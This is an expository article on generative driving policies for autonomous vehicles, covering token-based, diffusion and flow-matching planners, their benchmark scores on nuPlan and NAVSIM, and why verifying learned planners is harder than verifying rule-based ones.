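# Generative driving policies for connected and autonomous vehicles, and the problem of verifying them

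## What a driving policy is and what it means to verify one

A driving policy is the function that maps what an automated vehicle observes to what it does next. Engineers can write that function by hand, as formulas and conditions, or train a neural network to reproduce recorded human driving (imitation learning). A generative driving policy is a network that learns how likely each possible movement is in a given situation and then draws one at random according to those likelihoods. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines generative models in general by the same two steps, learning the distribution behind a body of data and then producing new examples that statistically resemble it. A chatbot produces sentences this way, while a generative driving policy produces trajectories, which are planned sequences of positions, headings and speeds over the next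 few seconds.

Verifying a policy means showing that it satisfies a precise statement of what the vehicle must or must not do. How fully anyone can do this depends on the policy's inputs, its outputs, and how much of the computation between them a person can understand.

### A cyclist ahead and a car coming the other way

Suppose a driving policy controls a car, called the ego vehicle, travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a two-lane road. A cyclist rides ahead of it at 5 metres per second, and another car approaches in the opposite lane. The ego vehicle can slow down and follow the cyclist, or move out and pass.

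Sensing comes first. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes what each sensor contributes. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance and gives three-dimensional geometry, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. Perception software turns these signals into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist 40 metres ahead and an oncoming car 180 metres ahead, each with a size and a velocity. Prediction then estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist may swerve round a pothole, and the oncoming driver may or may not brake. Planning chooses a trajectory for the ego vehicle, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats several times a second with fresh readings.

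The policy always includes the planning step. Depending on the design it may include everything before it as well.

A connected vehicle also receives radio messages from other vehicles or from roadside equipment. If the oncoming car is still behind a bend, no sensor on the ego vehicle can detect it, but a message with its position and speed can arrive in time. These messages add to what the policy observes, but they can arrive late, get lost or be false.

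### Three designs

In a rule-based planner, engineers write the rule for when to pass. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out 15 metres behind the cyclist and returns 15 metres in front. It gains 10 metres on the cyclist every second, so it spends 3 seconds in the opposite lane. The oncoming car also travels at 15 metres per second, so the two cars close at 30 metres per second. With 2 seconds in reserve, the rule permits the pass only if the gap is at least 30 × (3 + 2) = 150 metres. Anyone can read this rule, argue about the reserve and change it. But real roads require a large number of rules, many of them about courtesy and judgement. Tesla used to work in an explicit, modular way because it was easier to debug, according to its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy. But "codifying human values was really difficult", he said in remarks reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems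 are more similar than people think*.

The second design keeps the separate stages and replaces only the planner with a network. Perception still produces a list of objects and a map, which the network turns into a trajectory, as in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025). Engineers can still check whether a cyclist is on the object list. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that stages with clear objectives make failures easier to interpret, but it also finds the interfaces between stages brittle. A perception module may score well on detection and still discard information the planner needs. For example, the entry "cyclist, 5 metres per second" doesn't record that the cyclist glanced over their shoulder before swerving.

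An end-to-end network removes that bottleneck because engineers train the whole path from sensors to trajectory for the final driving task. Early versions went straight from a camera image to a steering angle. Most current ones have more structure than the name "end-to-end" suggests, as Guan and colleagues point out. *VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes only camera images, forms internal representations of lanes, road users and traffic signals, and assigns a probability to each of several thousand candidate trajectories. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end systems (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

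Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, as Axios notes, because a high bar favours the company with the longest record. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's own design, which is a mixture. Engineers jointly train learned components that pass rich numerical representations to one another, but the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts. A generative model proposes trajectories, and a separate layer in the vehicle checks each one. This layer is a runtime check, meaning a component that tests proposed trajectories while the vehicle drives and can replace them.

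### Why one situation has several good answers

In recordings of the cyclist scene, some drivers will wait and others will pass, and the recordings seldom show why. Jiang and colleagues use almost the same case, in which a driver may or may not yield to an oncoming vehicle, to argue that there is no single correct action for the network to learn.

The difficulty is easiest to see with a simpler obstacle. A barrel 0.6 metres wide stands in the middle of a broad one-way road. Half the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right. A network must output one number, ŷ, for the sideways position of the car as it reaches the barrel, and training adjusts the network to minimise the squared error. The average error is

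½(ŷ − 2)² + ½(ŷ + 2)² = ŷ² + 4.

This is smallest at ŷ = 0, where the car hits the barrel and the error is 4. At 2 metres to either side, where people drove, the error is 8, so under the training objective the crash has half the error of either human path. More data of the same kind will not help, because the value that minimises squared error is always the mean of the data. If 70% of drivers pass on the left, the mean shifts only 0.8 metres to the left, and a car 1.8 metres wide needs 1.2 metres to clear the barrel. Even if 80% passed on the left, the average path would still graze it.

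Researchers had already met this problem when forecasting how other vehicles will move. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) illustrates how a predictor that can give only one answer returns the mean of the possible futures, which may be an unrealistic path. In the cyclist scene, the car could follow at 5 metres per second or pass at 15. The mean of the two would put it astride the centre line at 10 metres per second, facing oncoming traffic.

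A generative planner avoids the average because it learns the whole distribution of actions given an observation, which Jiang and colleagues write as p(a|o). For the barrel, this distribution has one peak on the left, another on the right and almost nothing between them, so a sample nearly always falls on one side. Some planners represent the distribution by refining random noise step by step, and others by choosing among discrete candidates. The 2025 diffusion planner produced clearly distinct left turns, right turns and straight paths when it was run repeatedly from one starting position at an intersection without a route. When given the route, it turned left as instructed.

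*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found in experiments that planners using diffusion committed fewer dynamic infractions (those involving moving traffic) than planners that output a single estimate. The planner with the highest success rate combined diffusion with separate outputs for path and speed. It completed 1.6% less of its routes because it was less likely to commit an infraction to make progress.

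Sampling determines which side the car takes, but does not ensure that side is safe. If many recorded drivers passed cyclists too closely, the distribution will also have a peak at those close passes. Guan and colleagues warn that generative planners can produce plausible but unsafe trajectories that are hard to rank.

Conventional optimisers, which search for the best-scoring path under explicit constraints, also have trouble choosing which side of an obstacle to pass. A path on the left cannot change gradually into one on the right without crossing the obstacle, so the optimiser tends to stay on the side where its search began. One remedy is to solve a separate problem for every combination of sides, which for four obstacles means 2⁴ = 16 problems in each control cycle. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) instead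 trains a network to propose only the combination of sides and leaves the motion to the optimiser. The optimiser then solves at most two problems, one for the proposal and one for the combination already in use. The controller keeps the existing sides unless the proposal scores clearly better, which prevents it from wavering between left and right. In 100 simulated runs, this method reached 93% of the success rate of the full search.

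### Saying what the vehicle must do, and where

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, "give the cyclist enough room" becomes a specification when it states a distance, as in "the gap to the cyclist never falls below 1.5 metres while the car passes". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes formal languages for writing such statements, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so that a computer can check a recorded drive against them. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* gives the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that expresses common-sense driving rules, such as not rear-ending anyone, mathematically.

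Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A car that stays parked satisfies the 1.5-metre rule, so a useful specification must also require progress. A single recorded pass at 1.2 metres disproves the safety property, but no finite recording can disprove the liveness property that the car will eventually get past.

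Every specification applies only within an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. On the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself only inside such a domain, while a Level 5 vehicle would have no such restriction. A draft of the first global rules for fully automated driving systems required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. A United Nations forum approved the rules in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. If the domain included roads where oncoming cars travel at 30 metres per second, the gap required by the overtaking rule would grow from 150 to 225 metres.

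### Comparing a plan with a recording, or executing it

Open-loop evaluation compares a planned trajectory with what a human driver did in the same recorded situation, without executing the plan. It is easy to run and repeat, but it can give a planner that always crashes the same score as one that never does, as the barrel example shows. A planner that always drives into the barrel is always 2 metres from the recorded path. A planner that picks a side at random avoids the barrel, but it matches the recording only half the time and is 4 metres away otherwise, so its average error is also 2 metres.

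In closed-loop evaluation the vehicle executes the plan, in simulation or on a road, and the policy then has to deal with the result. Waymo compares replaying recorded data to "stepping into a video replay", where traffic moves but ignores the car. In a closed-loop simulation, an oncoming driver can brake when the ego vehicle pulls out. According to Guan and colleagues, the main difference is that open-loop evaluation scores the policy in situations that human drivers got into, while closed-loop evaluation scores it in situations that the policy itself brings about. A policy that drifts half a metre off the human path may soon face views that its training data barely contain. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Closed-loop results from simulation are limited by how realistically the simulator models other road users,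 such as cyclists.

### Proof, test and validation

In *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Seshia (2021) describes the specification as what the system must or must not do, and verification as why it does or does not meet the specification. Corso and colleagues supply notation that makes the different activities easy to compare. Let x be everything the environment does during a manoeuvre, such as the cyclist's swerve and the oncoming car's speed. Let f(x) be the course of events that results when the policy drives, and let ψ be the set of courses that the specification allows.

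Formal verification asks whether f(x) lies in ψ for every x in a stated set, and answers with a mathematical proof. For the overtaking rule the set might contain all oncoming speeds up to 15 metres per second and all swerves up to half a metre. Testing asks what happens for the particular values of x that somebody tries. A single failure refutes the specification, and a million successes leave open the values that nobody tried, though they can support an estimate of how often failures occur. Validation asks whether the system does its job on the roads where people will use it. A proof can be flawless and still fail here, if real drivers come round the bend at 20 metres per second or if 1.5 metres turns out to be too little beside a cyclist in a crosswind. (Corso and colleagues use "safety validation" more broadly, for a family of methods that mostly search simulations for failures.)

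A learned planner can also follow rules that no engineer wrote. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) studied a planner in four scenes much like the one with the cyclist, with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic that ruled out passing. The researchers rotated the ego vehicle by increasing angles and recorded the planner's target speed. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the target speed jumped to regular driving speed in all four scenes, although the oncoming traffic was still there. The planner had come to treat the car's own angle as a sign that the road was clear, and the researchers discovered this only because they ran the experiment.

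Learned planners are harder to verify than rule-based ones. An engineer can read the conditions in a rule-based planner, compare them with the specification, and sometimes prove that they satisfy it. In a learned planner, the conditions are spread over millions of numerical weights fitted to training examples. Koopman and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the training data therefore become the de facto requirements, and that nobody can easily say whether they are complete. Proof methods exist for small networks, but Corso and colleagues (2020) judged that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for them, and Guan and colleagues (2026) still find that formal verification of end-to-end policies is far less developed than benchmark testing. A developer who wants to put such a policy on the road therefore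 has to build a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use, largely from evidence weaker than proof.

The contrast applies only to the planning component. A rule-based planner usually takes its object list from neural networks too, and a proof about the 150-metre rule assumes the list is correct. If the perception network places the oncoming car at 200 metres when it is at 120, the planner will apply its rule correctly and pull out.

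## How generative planners produce trajectories

An 8-second trajectory with ten points a second contains 80 positions, and no network can store a separate probability for every combination of them. Generative planners therefore represent the probability distribution over trajectories indirectly. Token-based planners divide a trajectory into a sequence of choices from a fixed set and learn the probability of each choice given the earlier ones. Diffusion and flow-matching planners start from random numbers, or from a rough guess, and learn to correct them until they form a trajectory like the recorded ones.

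### Motion as a sequence of tokens

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) applied the same procedure to traffic. The model, built at Waymo, only forecasts how road users will move, but Waymo researchers later turned the same design into a planner.

MotionLM generates trajectories in half-second steps. In each step, a road user moves some distance along its initial heading and some distance across it. MotionLM divides the range from −18 to +18 metres into 128 bins for each direction. Eighteen metres in half a second is 36 metres per second (130 km/h), which covers more than 99% of the dataset. Encoding both distances directly would require 128 × 128 = 16,384 tokens. Because speeds change smoothly, each token instead encodes how many bins the displacement has shifted in each direction since the previous step,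 with zero meaning no change. Thirteen options per direction are enough, which reduces the vocabulary to 13 × 13 = 169 tokens. An 8-second trajectory is a string of 16 tokens.

At 15 metres per second, the car behind the cyclist covers 7.5 metres per step. If it holds its speed and lane, its token string is all zeros. To brake, it needs tokens that shorten the forward displacement. If the 13 options run evenly from six bins fewer to six bins more, and each bin is about 0.28 metres wide, the strongest braking token removes 1.7 metres from the next step, a deceleration of nearly 7 metres per second squared. That is hard braking, but a car on dry tarmac can brake somewhat harder, so the vocabulary alone limits which manoeuvres the model can express.

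*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) builds its vocabulary from recorded trajectories. It cuts them into half-second pieces, groups similar pieces with a clustering algorithm and keeps representative ones as tokens. The vocabulary has 512 tokens in the smallest network and 2,048 in the largest, and vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each have a separate one. *SMART* also cuts the lanes on the map into pieces of at most 5 metres and turns those into tokens.

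Wu and colleagues compared these clustered tokens with tokens learned by a second network. When both versions were trained and tested on Waymo's data, the learned tokens did slightly better on measures of interaction between road users, scoring 0.810 against 0.803. When both were trained on a different dataset, nuPlan, and tested on Waymo's, the clustered tokens did clearly better, scoring 0.785 against 0.687. Wu and colleagues suspect that the second network had memorised features of its training data. Moving a planner to a new city creates the same kind of mismatch between the data it was trained on and the conditions it meets.

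### Learning and sampling joint futures

Let S stand for the scene: the map, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements. Let aₜⁿ be the token of road user n at step t, and let Aₜ be the tokens of all road users at that step. MotionLM gives a complete joint future the probability

p(A₁, …, A₁₆ | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ p(aₜⁿ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S).

The product over time steps is exact because any joint probability factorises this way, but the product over road users assumes that they act independently within each half-second step, given what all of them did before. Seff and colleagues justify this assumption by human reaction times, since an unimpaired driver generally needs at least 500 milliseconds to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

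Training adjusts the network to make the recorded tokens as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log p over them. A recorded token adds 0.69 to this loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the network gave it 0.01. The loss is lowest when the network reproduces the proportions in the data, whereas squared error is lowest when it predicts the average. If half the recorded drivers begin to pull out behind the cyclist and half stay in lane, and the network gives pulling out a probability p, the average loss is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. A token halfway between the two manoeuvres gets almost no probability because hardly anyone drove that way.

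During training, the network continues from recorded tokens. In use, it continues from its own earlier choices, so small errors can accumulate. SMART addresses this by sometimes replacing a training token with a near neighbour, so that the network also learns to continue from slightly wrong positions.

To generate a future, the model draws one token for every road user, adds these to the history and draws again. In the cyclist scene, once the ego vehicle's tokens start moving it into the opposite lane, the oncoming car's next tokens can make it brake in response. Forecasts that treat each road user separately cannot include such reactions. Seff and colleagues found that two predicted road users collided in 4.0% of scenes with separate forecasts and in 2.9% when the road users could react to each other twice a second.

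A planner's predictions must also respect the order of cause and effect. Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting behind a stopped car, and its planner predicts what will happen if it drives forward. In the recordings, when a following car moved off, the car in front had nearly always moved off too. A model that lets the forecast for the front car depend on the follower's whole future can therefore predict that the front car will move out of the way, and rate driving forward as safe when it could cause a rear-end collision. MotionLM avoids this error because each token depends only on earlier ones.

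Each draw from the model produces one possible future, so for their benchmark entry the researchers drew 512 futures from each of eight copies of the model and grouped them into six representative ones, each with a probability. More draws take longer. For two road users and one copy of the model, 16 draws took 20 milliseconds on a recent graphics processor and 256 draws took 138 milliseconds.

SMART samples from the five most probable tokens at each step. Always choosing the most probable token reduced variety, while sampling from more tokens let errors compound into unrealistic motion. SMART was built to simulate traffic, and its use as a planner was left for future work.

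### How performance grows with data and computing power

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, asked whether token models of driving improve as predictably as language models do. They trained 84 versions of a MotionLM-style network, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each model took 5 seconds of history as input and predicted the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users.

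The loss fell as a power of the computing budget C. The researchers also looked for the best balance between network size and amount of data at each budget. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, so with ten times the budget, the best network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same budget, the best driving model has roughly a fiftieth of the parameters of the best language model. The researchers suggest that this is because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of data to cover the rare cases, and because driving takes less stored knowledge than language. Small networks also run faster, which is useful in a car.

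Wu and colleagues had found a similar trend on a smaller scale. In their fit, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the reducible loss, the part that training can remove, by about 30%.

To test whether a lower loss meant better driving, the Waymo researchers turned their forecasters into planners. They gave each model a route, trained it briefly to output only the ego vehicle's movements, and ran it in 30-second closed-loop simulations. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 trajectories. The planner chose the one with the smallest average distance to the others, with a bonus for progress, and executed the first tenth of a second of it. Because the planner picks one of the samples, it avoids the averaging that led into the barrel.

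Baniodeh and colleagues found that the number of failed simulations fell as training compute rose. Earlier studies had often found that better open-loop scores did not bring better closed-loop driving, but the team points out that those studies compared different architectures, while theirs changed only the scale. They counted a run as failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of these three conditions measure how closely the car kept to a human pace, so the result does not show how quickly collisions alone decline. The researchers also caution that their compute budgets span too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving quality. Even the loss levels off towards a minimum, which may reflect the real unpredictability of drivers or may come from limited data and a simplified description of the scene.

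### Diffusion: from noise to a trajectory

A diffusion model leaves positions as continuous numbers and generates the whole trajectory at once. Training begins by spoiling recorded trajectories. If x⁽⁰⁾ is a recorded trajectory and ε is a set of random numbers from a bell curve, then

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = αₜ x⁽⁰⁾ + σₜ ε, with αₜ² + σₜ² = 1.

As t rises from 0 to 1, σₜ grows and αₜ shrinks, until almost nothing of the recording remains. The network receives the noisy trajectory, the noise level t and a description C of the scene, and outputs an estimate μ of the clean trajectory. Training minimises the average of

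‖μ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, t, C) − x⁽⁰⁾‖².

This is the same squared error that drove the car into the barrel when a network produced its output in one step. It doesn't cause that problem here because the network averages only over the clean trajectories that could lie behind this particular noisy one. If half the drivers pass the barrel at +2 metres and half at −2, the best estimate for a noisy value x is 2 tanh(2αx/σ²). With heavy noise (σ = 0.9), x = 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.62 metres, which is slightly to the right but still between the two paths. With less noise (σ = 0.5), the same x gives 1.94 metres, almost exactly where the right-hand drivers went.

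Generation runs this process backwards. It starts from pure noise, takes the network's estimate, moves part of the way towards it, and repeats at a lower noise level. The early estimates are averages, but the sampler takes only a small step towards each. By the time the noise is low, the sample has drifted to one side, and the estimates are on that side too. Since the starting noise is as likely to lean left as right, about half the finished samples pass on each side.

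The network's estimate also gives the score, (αₜμ − x⁽ᵗ⁾)/σₜ², which points in the direction where the probability of a noisy trajectory rises fastest.

### Flow matching: a straighter path

Flow matching replaces the noise schedule with a straight line. Let x₀ now be the random starting point and x₁ the recorded trajectory, so that time runs from noise to data. The point at time t is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

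and it moves along this line with the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network sees xₜ, t and the scene, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and that velocity. To generate a trajectory, the planner starts at a random x₀ and follows the predicted velocities. Nearly straight paths need few steps, which saves computing time.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), working largely at the Chinese company Meituan, shortened the path further in *DriveAnchor* by starting from rough guesses. They selected 2,398 varied trajectories, called anchors, from more than 100 million recorded frames. In training, they paired each recording with its 50 nearest anchors, shifted the anchors slightly at random, and trained the network to predict the remaining displacement x₁ − xₜ, which is (1 − t) times the velocity. An anchor that passes the barrel on the left therefore pairs mainly with recordings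 that also pass on the left, so the network does little averaging between left and right passes.

The planner corrects its anchors with two passes of this network. A second network can first shift them towards a requested corridor. Two passes of each network took 2.06 milliseconds on an Nvidia chip made for vehicles, and the team ran the system on urban roads. When the planner was trained by imitation alone, 27% of its candidate trajectories in 10,000 internal scenarios hit a fixed obstacle or road edge within the shorter of two time horizons. Further training that rewarded collision-free output cut this to 2.9%. Both figures include candidates that a separate selector later discards for failing its collision or motion checks.

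### Diffusion Planner as a full example

Diffusion Planner, the system behind *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, works from an object list and a map. Its input covers a radius of 100 metres and includes:

- up to 32 neighbouring road users, each with a size, a type and two seconds of past positions, headings and velocities
- up to 70 lane segments, each described by 20 points, with speed limits and the state of traffic lights
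- fixed objects
- the lanes that make up the route

The planner jointly outputs a plan for the ego vehicle and a forecast for its ten nearest neighbours, giving the position and heading of each at 80 moments over the next 8 seconds. Position and heading take two numbers each, so the output contains 11 × 80 × 4 = 3,520 numbers. The diffusion process removes noise from all of them together, so it generates the ego vehicle's plan to pull out and the oncoming car's expected response at the same time. Ten denoising steps take about 0.05 seconds on a workstation graphics processor, so the planner can produce a new 8-second plan about 20 times a second. It normally uses low-temperature sampling, which reduces the randomness of the draw and makes successive plans more stable.

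The planner receives the ego vehicle's current position and heading but not its speed, acceleration or rate of turn. Adding those three inputs lowered its score on a set of test scenarios from 89.19 to 78.65. The researchers suspect that the network learns a shortcut. A car that is braking in a recording usually keeps braking, so the network can copy the current motion without taking the reason for it into account. Training also shifts the starting position slightly so that the network learns to return to the human path.

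The paper acknowledges that the planner performs poorly when it has to move far to the side. Most of its training scenarios involve driving straight, and few include lane changes or swerves around obstacles. Passing a cyclist is among the rarest manoeuvres in such data.

### Steering the samples with a cost

Engineers often want to change a trained planner's behaviour without training it again, for instance to keep a larger distance from other cars. Diffusion Planner does this with guidance. Let q(x) be the learned distribution over trajectories, and let E(x) be a cost that is high for undesirable ones. The planner then aims to sample from

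p(x) = q(x) e^(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = log q(x) − E(x) − log Z. The sampler needs only the direction in which this quantity rises, and the slope of a constant is zero, so

∇ log p(x) = ∇ log q(x) − ∇E(x).

The trained network already supplies the first term. At every denoising step, guidance subtracts the gradient of the cost function, which pushes the sample towards trajectories with lower cost.

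There is one complication. The sampler works on noisy trajectories, while the cost only makes sense for clean ones. An exact calculation would average e^(−E) over all the clean trajectories that might lie behind the noisy one. Diffusion Planner instead computes the cost of the network's single estimate μ:

∇ log pₜ(x⁽ᵗ⁾) ≈ ∇ log qₜ(x⁽ᵗ⁾) − ∇E(μ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, t, C)).

This shortcut needs no extra training, but it is crude in the early steps. While the estimated path still lies between passing the barrel on the left and passing it on the right, the planner computes the cost of a path that no finished sample would take.

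The planner uses costs for collisions, leaving the drivable area, discomfort and deviation from a target speed, each of which must be a smooth function. A yes-or-no collision test has no useful gradient, so the collision cost depends on the distance between the ego vehicle and the predicted positions of neighbouring vehicles. If the planner predicts a neighbour's path wrongly, it also computes the wrong collision cost.

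Guidance makes bad trajectories rarer but cannot exclude them, because it weights each trajectory by e^(−E), which is greater than zero for every finite cost E. Suppose a close pass of the cyclist has a cost of 3, giving it a weight of about 0.05, and every other trajectory has a cost of 0. If 1% of the learned distribution consists of close passes, guidance reduces their share to about 0.05%. If half of it does, because most drivers in the data were careless, their share is still about 4.7%. An infinite cost would rule them out in the formula but give the sampler no usable slope, so rejecting a trajectory outright takes a separate safety filter.

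Guidance also accounts only for what the cost function includes. In one of the paper's examples, another vehicle approached the ego vehicle from behind. With only a collision cost, the ego vehicle avoided it by veering off the road. When the researchers added a cost for leaving the drivable area, the ego vehicle stayed on the road and still avoided the collision. They could fix this case because they saw what was missing, but each further requirement needs its own term, and researchers have to balance the terms against one another.

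### Scores on nuPlan

Researchers have tested most of these planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its Val14 test set contains roughly 1,100 scenarios of 14 types, which the planner drives in closed-loop simulation. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in non-reactive mode and move according to a simple car-following model in reactive mode.

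The simulator scores each scenario from 0 to 100. According to *PC-Diffuser* (2026), it takes a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2), then multiplies the result by factors that halve it or reduce it to zero for serious violations.

Diffusion Planner scored 89.87 on Val14 in non-reactive mode. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows the centre line of the lane, scored 92.84, and a replay of the recorded human drivers scored 93.53. Adding an existing rule-based refinement module, which generates shifted variants of the planner's trajectories, scores them and picks the best, raised Diffusion Planner's score to 94.26. A planner can outscore the human replay because drivers lose points for going slightly over the speed limit.

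PDM-Closed also beats the unrefined planner in reactive mode, by 92.12 to 82.80. On Test14-hard, Diffusion Planner leads by 75.99 to 65.08 in non-reactive mode, but that set consists of scenarios picked because rule-based planners struggle with them, which favours the learned planner. The Diffusion Planner team also collected 200 hours of data with a delivery vehicle that often uses bicycle lanes. After the team adapted each planner to this vehicle, Diffusion Planner scored 92.08 and PDM-Closed scored 80.95. The team attributes the gap to features of PDM-Closed that suit nuPlan in particular.

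An average score also gives little idea of how often a planner crashes. *PC-Diffuser* reports that the unmodified Diffusion Planner collided in 68 scenarios in reactive mode, about 7% of Val14.

### Planners of 2026

Later planners have narrowed the gap to PDM-Closed. FlowDrive uses flow matching, while *G2DP* (2026) guides diffusion with a grid over space and time. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates two, four or eight candidate trajectories with diffusion and uses a trained selector to choose among them. The table compares their nuPlan scores.

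| Planner | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving, replayed | 93.53 | 80.32 | 85.96 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 75.99 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 94.26 | 92.90 | 78.87 |
| FlowDrive | 91.21 | 85.37 | 77.86 |
| G2DP | 92.26 | 83.91 | 80.05 |
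| ExecDiffuser | 92.37 | 87.11 | 79.13 |

(The human replay scores poorly in reactive mode because the recorded car cannot respond when the simulated traffic departs from the recording.)

ExecDiffuser comes within half a point of PDM-Closed on Val14 in non-reactive mode but is five points behind in reactive mode. It uses no refinement, but it does apply rules to discard candidates that leave the drivable area or lead to an imminent collision. If none remain, it carries out a fixed emergency manoeuvre.

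Pei and colleagues also found that better candidate trajectories can lead to worse driving. When they improved the trajectory generator and kept an older selector, the score of the best available candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the score of the candidate the selector chose fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The selector had been trained to prefer trajectories that resembled human driving, which did not teach it to recognise the best of the new ones.

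interPlan tests planners on 335 handcrafted scenarios that are rare in ordinary recordings, such as pedestrians stepping into the road. Pei and colleagues report a score of 38.35 for ExecDiffuser and 24.71 for Diffusion Planner. *GRID-Planner* (2026), which adds rewards to the training of a diffusion planner, reports 57.25 for its own system and 52.90 for Diffusion Planner. Because Diffusion Planner's score is more than twice as high in the second paper, only the differences within each paper carry much information. In the second paper, the new system scores much higher than Diffusion Planner in dense traffic (65.37 against 49.71) and with jaywalking pedestrians (43.20 against 26.20). It scores slightly lower (58.77 against 60.48) when edging around an obstacle, the manoeuvre closest to passing the cyclist.

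Some of the newest systems combine both families. *ChainFlow-VLA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first produces several rough trajectories one time step after another, as a token model does. At each step, a network outputs an acceleration and a rate of turn, and a simple model of a vehicle's motion converts these into the next position, so a car could physically follow every proposal. A diffusion model then generates a correction to each proposal, guided by information about the scene from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. Despite the system's name, this stage uses diffusion, not flow matching. A scoring network then picks the final trajectory.

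The team measured what each part adds on the NAVSIM benchmark. Their starting system scored 93.7. Step-by-step proposals raised this to 94.0, the diffusion stage to 94.1 and the vision-language model to 94.8, so most of the gain came from a better understanding of the scene. Using the diffusion stage to generate corrections also helped, since a version that generated whole trajectories scored only 92.89. With 12 denoising steps instead of 4, the complete system reached 94.85, compared with 94.8 for human drivers.

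NAVSIM is an easier test than nuPlan in one important respect. As *BLUE* (2026) describes it, the planner sees the scene once and outputs a single 4-second trajectory, which a simulated car follows while the other traffic replays its recording. The planner never has to deal with the results of its own errors. *MORE* (2026) gives the formula for the score:

NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12.

NC stands for the absence of at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. The human drivers scored 100 on both NC and DAC, and 87.5 on EP. The 94.8 version of ChainFlow-VLA scored 99.2 on NC, 99.0 on DAC and 91.9 on EP. A DAC of 99.0 means that it left the drivable area in roughly 120 of about 12,000 test samples. Its higher EP score made up for its lower NC and DAC scores, so its total equalled that of the human drivers.

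## Why small errors grow, and how training in simulation reduces them

Once a policy drifts from the path a human driver would take, it encounters situations that its training data barely cover, so its next error is likely to be larger. A network that predicts human driving well can therefore still drive badly.

### How errors compound

The standard analysis appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, building on a theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, measured in situations that the expert got into, and each step costs at most 1. Over T steps, the policy's expected cost J(π) and the expert's expected cost J(π*) satisfy

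J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The two factors of T arise because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can then spoil up to T steps.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If errors didn't affect later decisions, it would make 0.1 errors on average in 10 seconds, or 100 decisions. In the worst case, one error puts the car in an unfamiliar situation and every later decision is wrong too. The probability that decision t is wrong is then 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the expected total over 100 decisions is 4.9 errors (the bound is 10). Over 20 seconds, the average is 0.2 errors if they don't affect later decisions and 18.8 in the worst case, so doubling the time nearly quadruples the worst-case number of errors.

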